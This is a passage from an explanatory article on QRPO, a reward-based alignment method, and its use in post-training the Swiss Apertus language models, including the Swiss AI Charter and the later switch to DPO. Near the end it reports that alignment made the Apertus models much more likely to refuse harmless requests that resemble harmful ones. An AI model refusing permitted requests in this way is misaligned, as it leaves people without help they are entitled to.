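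The threshold also helps explain the familiar puzzle of why preferred answers become less likely during DPO training. QRPO's results closely matched the theory's predictions on a preference dataset where the preferred answers had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the threshold of 0.77 lies between the two, and QRPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely after a brief initial dip in both. With β at 0.01 or below, the threshold is at least 0.95, and both groups became less likely.

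### The case for absolute rewards

With a pointwise reward, QRPO can use the reward of each answer, not just the difference between two answers. Suppose one prompt has answers at quantiles 0.95 and 0.85, and another has answers at 0.25 and 0.15. Both pairs differ by 0.1, so a method that uses only differences treats them alike. With β = 0.1, QRPO raises the probability of both answers to the first prompt, which are above the threshold, and lowers the probability of both answers to the second, which are below it.

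Matrenok and colleagues also argue that turning scores into preferences can bring back a bias towards long answers. ArmoRM's training was designed to counteract this bias, but a preference label does not record how much better an answer is or why. To test this, they compared each trained model's log-ratios with the length of its answers relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO gave longer answers larger log-ratios. SimPO's answers were shorter overall, but the trend was just as strong. The trend was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL.

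This result supports training on scores instead of preferences. It doesn't show that absolute scores are better than relative ones, because REBEL also avoided the trend using only differences between scores. QRPO also gave long answers on UltraFeedback, so a weak link between length and log-ratio does not guarantee short answers. ArmoRM still favoured length on chats unlike those in its training data.

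Matrenok and colleagues divide alignment algorithms into policy improvement methods, which raise the objective step by step, and policy fitting methods, which train the model to match the known solution. They prefer this to the division researchers often make between "RL" methods such as PPO and "direct alignment" methods such as DPO. PPO and GRPO are policy improvement methods, while DPO, REBEL and QRPO are policy fitting methods, but all of them pursue the same KL-regularized objective. If QRPO uses online data, its update takes the form of an ordinary policy gradient, with the quantile reward minus the KL penalty as the reward and β log Z as the baseline. This baseline equals the average penalized reward of the best policy, whereas PPO and GRPO compare answers with the current policy's expected or average performance.

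### Limits and rival methods

The quantile reward becomes less useful as the model improves. Once nearly all its answers beat those of the reference model, their quantiles cluster near 1 and no longer distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Matrenok and colleagues propose updating the reference model between training rounds. They also prove that, for a fixed reward, N rounds with a given β lead to the same optimal policy as one round with β/N. The equivalence isn't exact for QRPO, because its quantiles change whenever the reference model does.

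Converting scores to quantiles also discards the distances between them. QRPO uses only an answer's rank, whether the answer is slightly or vastly better than the rest. A transformation can change the shape of the quantiles' distribution, but the researchers leave open which shape suits which task.

Rewards with only a few possible values cause a different problem. If a program either passes or fails, many answers tie, the quantiles no longer spread evenly and the formula for Z no longer holds. Matrenok and colleagues derived a version that estimates the probability of each reward value, but they did not test it. This is one reason they used the share of tests passed as the reward on LeetCode. The untested version matters in practice because pass-or-fail rewards are common in training for mathematics and programming.

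The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of any comparison with PPO or GRPO. Matrenok and colleagues tested only offline and off-policy training, so that they could compare QRPO with other fitting methods, and left online data for later work. Their results don't show whether, or how much, avoiding online sampling reduces QRPO's performance. The researchers who designed QRPO ran all the comparisons, and none of the models has more than 8 billion parameters.

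An earlier method, DRO, also used pointwise rewards without online data. It used the same regression as QRPO but learned Z alongside the policy, which requires a second learned function. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out because of this added complexity and the lack of an open implementation. They also left out KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, because it departs from the KL-regularized objective and had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests.

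Arnal and colleagues (2025) instead adapted a policy gradient method to off-policy data in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the same NeurIPS conference. In a simple simulated problem and in training language models to reason, they found that off-policy updates work better when they emphasise positive rewards over negative ones. QRPO with a small β does nearly the reverse, since most of its updates make answers less likely. The two methods define positive and negative differently, so the finding does not refute QRPO, but it is another reason for caution about very small values of β.

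## Post-training the Apertus models, 2025 to 2026

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a family of language models that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) develop within the Swiss AI Initiative. The models are fully open, meaning the developers publish the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first release, of September 2025, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers pretrained both models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies of pages saved before the opt-out.

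### Moalla's role

The 2025 report lists Moalla in a core team of 17 and, in its appendix on contributions, among 35 people who worked on post-training. Matrenok is also on the post-training list, and Gulcehre advised the project, so all three researchers who developed QRPO took part.

Moalla describes himself as co-lead of the 70B model's post-training and says he built its offline post-training pipeline. The pipeline let the team generate and score all the answers before training began.

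### From example answers to scored answers

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 3.8 million examples, although the sources in their table add up to nearly 4.2 million. They tested eight versions of the data mixture on benchmarks. About a third of the final data came from general multilingual collections. Another 23% covered regional and less common languages, including 46,000 examples in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language.

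The team used only datasets whose licenses allow redistribution and commercial use. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this rule in *Apertus*, the conference version of their report. They fine-tuned an unfinished 8B model on Tulu 3, a public collection of post-training data, with and without the datasets that broke the rule. Removing those datasets lowered the average of 13 benchmark scores from 0.466 to 0.435.

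Two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, account for the whole drop. One score fell from 0.538 to 0.391, and the other, with stricter marking, fell from 0.513 to 0.253. The remaining 11 scores averaged 0.455 before and 0.456 after. On Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the test, the model lost only 0.029. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the form of the model's answers rather than a loss of knowledge.

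For alignment, the team divided its prompts into 380,537 standard ones and 72,698 controversial ones. The team collected 21 answers to each standard prompt. Five Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, generated two answers each, one of them after being instructed to be truthful, helpful or honest. One of the Qwen models generated another answer in a persona based on the Swiss AI Charter, the project's statement of principles. The SFT version of Apertus generated the other ten, which also served as the reference answers for QRPO's quantiles.

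Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored all the answers to the standard prompts. The team then kept two answers per prompt, one drawn from those that scored higher than all ten Apertus answers and one from those that scored below their 20th percentile. In preliminary experiments, the quality of the training answers had mattered little within a reasonable range, but answers at the extremes had a slight advantage.

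With this selection, the better answer always has a quantile of 1 and the worse one a quantile of 0.2 or less. The scores therefore add little to a label of "better" or "worse", even though this extra information is supposed to distinguish QRPO from DPO.

### Length-normalized QRPO

The Apertus team followed the example of the Tülu 3 models and adjusted the training loss for the length of each answer. In ordinary QRPO, β is the same for every answer. The length-normalized version replaces it throughout the loss with b = β/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y. The partition function becomes

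Z_b = b(exp(1/b) − 1).

The loss multiplies each answer's log-ratio by b. That log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of the answer's tokens, so dividing by |y| turns the sum into an average. Ordinary QRPO sets a target for the whole answer, which the model can reach on a long answer through tiny changes to each token's probability. With normalization, a given difference in quantile requires the same average change per token at any length. The team set β to 5. If two answers have the same length and one's quantile is 0.1 lower, its target log-ratio per token is 0.02 lower, which is about 2% less probability for a typical token.

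The average b across the training data was about 0.03, which is between the very small values that did best in QRPO's original chat tests and the 0.1 that its developers suggest for large projects. The threshold above which an answer should become more likely now depends on the answer's length. It is about 0.77 for a 50-token answer, where b is 0.1, and about 0.95 for a 500-token answer, where b is 0.01. Because the selected answers come from the two ends of the scale, QRPO should make one more likely and the other less likely at both lengths.

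Normalization weakens the theory behind QRPO. The partition function should be a single number for each prompt, but Z_b differs between long and short answers. As a result, the target probabilities may not add up to 1 unless long and short reference answers have the same spread of ranks. In practice, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that normalization consistently improved both QRPO and DPO.

The team also compared QRPO with DPO. The two methods gave similar results on the 8B model, but QRPO did better on the 70B model, so the team chose it for both. The 70B result extends the evidence for QRPO well beyond the 8-billion-parameter models on which it was originally tested. The researchers give no scores where they explain this choice, so readers cannot judge how large or reliable the advantage was.

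### The Swiss AI Charter

Reward models learn a general idea of a good answer, which works for most technical and factual questions but is less suitable for moral and political ones, where preferences differ between countries. The team therefore trained Apertus on controversial prompts using scores for how well each answer followed the Swiss AI Charter.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, classified prompts as controversial if their answers depended on a person's ideological commitments. Its classifications were 73% accurate against 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL. Any two volunteers gave the same label 66% of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on 52% of the items. Some of the classifier's errors therefore reflect disagreement among people about which prompts are controversial.

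The Charter has 11 articles and draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. The articles cover qualities of a good answer, such as accuracy and courtesy, as well as harm, privacy, group decisions and long-term consequences. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI develop no separate interests, "including any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

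To score an answer, the team gave Qwen3-32B the full Charter, the question and the answer, and asked for a rating from 1 to 9. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, if it gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score would be 7.4. Direct comparisons between two answers had worked slightly better in tests but took more computation, so the team used them only to rank the five answers with the highest scores. QRPO can use this mixture of scores and rankings because it needs only ranks.

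Hernández-Cano and colleagues also asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article of the Charter. Among non-neutral replies, agreement ranged from 92.6% for the article on professional limits to 99.4% for those on response quality and on knowledge and reasoning. The researchers write that the results give them confidence that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values".

The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion. Few people would object to clear answers or the prevention of harm, and the main question presented each principle on its own. Controversial prompts are difficult because principles conflict, and respondents did not see how the model would resolve such conflicts. When asked in a second task to rank the articles by importance, they placed the one on resolving value conflicts near the bottom.

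Qwen3-32B sorted the prompts, wrote some of the answers and scored them all, so any preference for its own style would have passed straight into the training data. The test of the scoring method had the same weakness, because Qwen3-32B made a good answer worse step by step and the team then checked whether the model's own scores followed the decline. Success on this test doesn't show that the scores match the judgement of Swiss residents. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to let the public and other institutions help revise the Charter, which would answer concerns about who writes the principles but not about how a model applies them.

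### How the first models performed

In the conference version, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare the finished models with others on groups of benchmarks. The table gives average scores for the two Apertus models and a few of the others. OLMo 2 is fully open, while the developers of Llama and Qwen release the weights but not the training data.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Instruction following | Cultural knowledge |
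|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 61.8 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 61.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.2 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 83.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.6 | 85.7 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 69.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 56.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 48.8 | 70.3 | 58.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 65.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 81.2 | 62.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

The 8B model led fully open models of similar size in knowledge, instruction following and cultural knowledge. The 70B model was less impressive for its size, since OLMo 2, with fewer than half as many parameters, beat it in four of the six groups. Both Apertus models were weak in coding and mathematics. SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, scored 71.2 in coding and 52.1 in mathematics, ahead of Apertus 70B in both.

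Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had gone through further reinforcement learning, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance by running code the model wrote. The team had not yet applied RLVR to Apertus.

The scores are for complete models, so they don't separate the effect of QRPO from that of pretraining or SFT. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house, and the Basel news outlet Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

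### Apertus 1.5 and the move to DPO

Apertus 1.5 was released on July 24, 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The new models can also process images and audio, and they have an optional thinking mode for reasoning before they answer. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the team continued pretraining both original models and then rebuilt the post-training. The new post-training includes the missing RLVR stage, with about 349,000 prompts, mostly in mathematics, instruction following, code, multilingual reasoning and vision.

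The results suggest that the lack of RLVR only partly explains the first models' weakness in mathematics. On the MATH benchmark, the 8B model improved from 19.0% in version 1.0 to 41.2% in version 1.5. It had reached 35.2% after SFT, and reinforcement learning added 4.5 points. The 70B model rose from 27.8% to 52.9%, with 7.8 points from reinforcement learning. Better pretraining and example answers accounted for much of the rest.

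For alignment, the team replaced QRPO with DPO, mainly in its online form. During training, the 8B model generated 12 answers to each prompt, another model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The same procedure made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so the team first trained it with DPO on a fixed set of answers from 24 other models.

Xu and colleagues do not mention QRPO in their account of alignment, so that account does not compare it with the new method. But two of their choices go against the arguments for QRPO. Online sampling proved practical, with each run taking less than 12 hours on 24 computing nodes for the 8B model and 144 for the 70B model. They also cite evidence that improvement comes from the gap in quality between two answers, not the absolute quality of either, whereas the case for QRPO rests partly on the value of absolute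 scores.

DPO raised the average on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. It also raised the 8B model's score on a new test of agreement with the Charter from 34.3% to 56.8%, although the DPO training scored answers only for helpfulness and did not use the Charter. The test may therefore measure general answer quality as much as any particular set of values.

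A final stage trained the 8B model on the Charter directly through self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model answers a prompt, and a Qwen model reads the answer alongside the Charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The trainers calculate the model's probability for each token of the original answer with the advice in the prompt, then train the model to give probabilities closer to those without seeing the advice. This method gives the model more guidance than a rating from 1 to 9, and the stage raised the Charter score by another 9.9 points.

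The team left SDPO out of the 70B release because the model got worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings. With the settings corrected, training was stable, but the Charter score rose by only 2.4%. At both sizes, alignment made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Apertus 1.5 70B beat its predecessor on all 19 benchmarks in the main comparison of finished models. The score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 65.1% to 87.8%. The model still trails the strongest open-weight models on most measures. Neither Moalla nor Gulcehre appears on the report's title page, though Matrenok is among the contributors.

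### Google DeepMind and current position

Moalla also worked as a student researcher at Google DeepMind in Paris, with the team that post-trains Gemma, a family of open-weight models. He names Alexandre Ramé as his host and describes the project as using diversity to improve sampling and test-time scaling in reinforcement learning. Test-time scaling means using more computation on each question, for example by generating several answers and choosing the best (best-of-N sampling), which helps only if the answers differ. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but if all five attempts are the same, the chance remains 20%. As of January 2026, Moalla's list of selected publications includes no paper from the placement.

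At that time he was in the final year of his doctorate and considering full-time jobs in Zurich, Paris or London, starting in the autumn. EPFL still listed him as a doctoral student in August 2026, and it is unclear whether he has since defended his thesis or taken a new post. He belongs to two labs at EPFL, CLAIRE and that of Martin Jaggi, one of the three leaders of Apertus. Moalla makes no statement about AI safety, risk or governance on his personal site.
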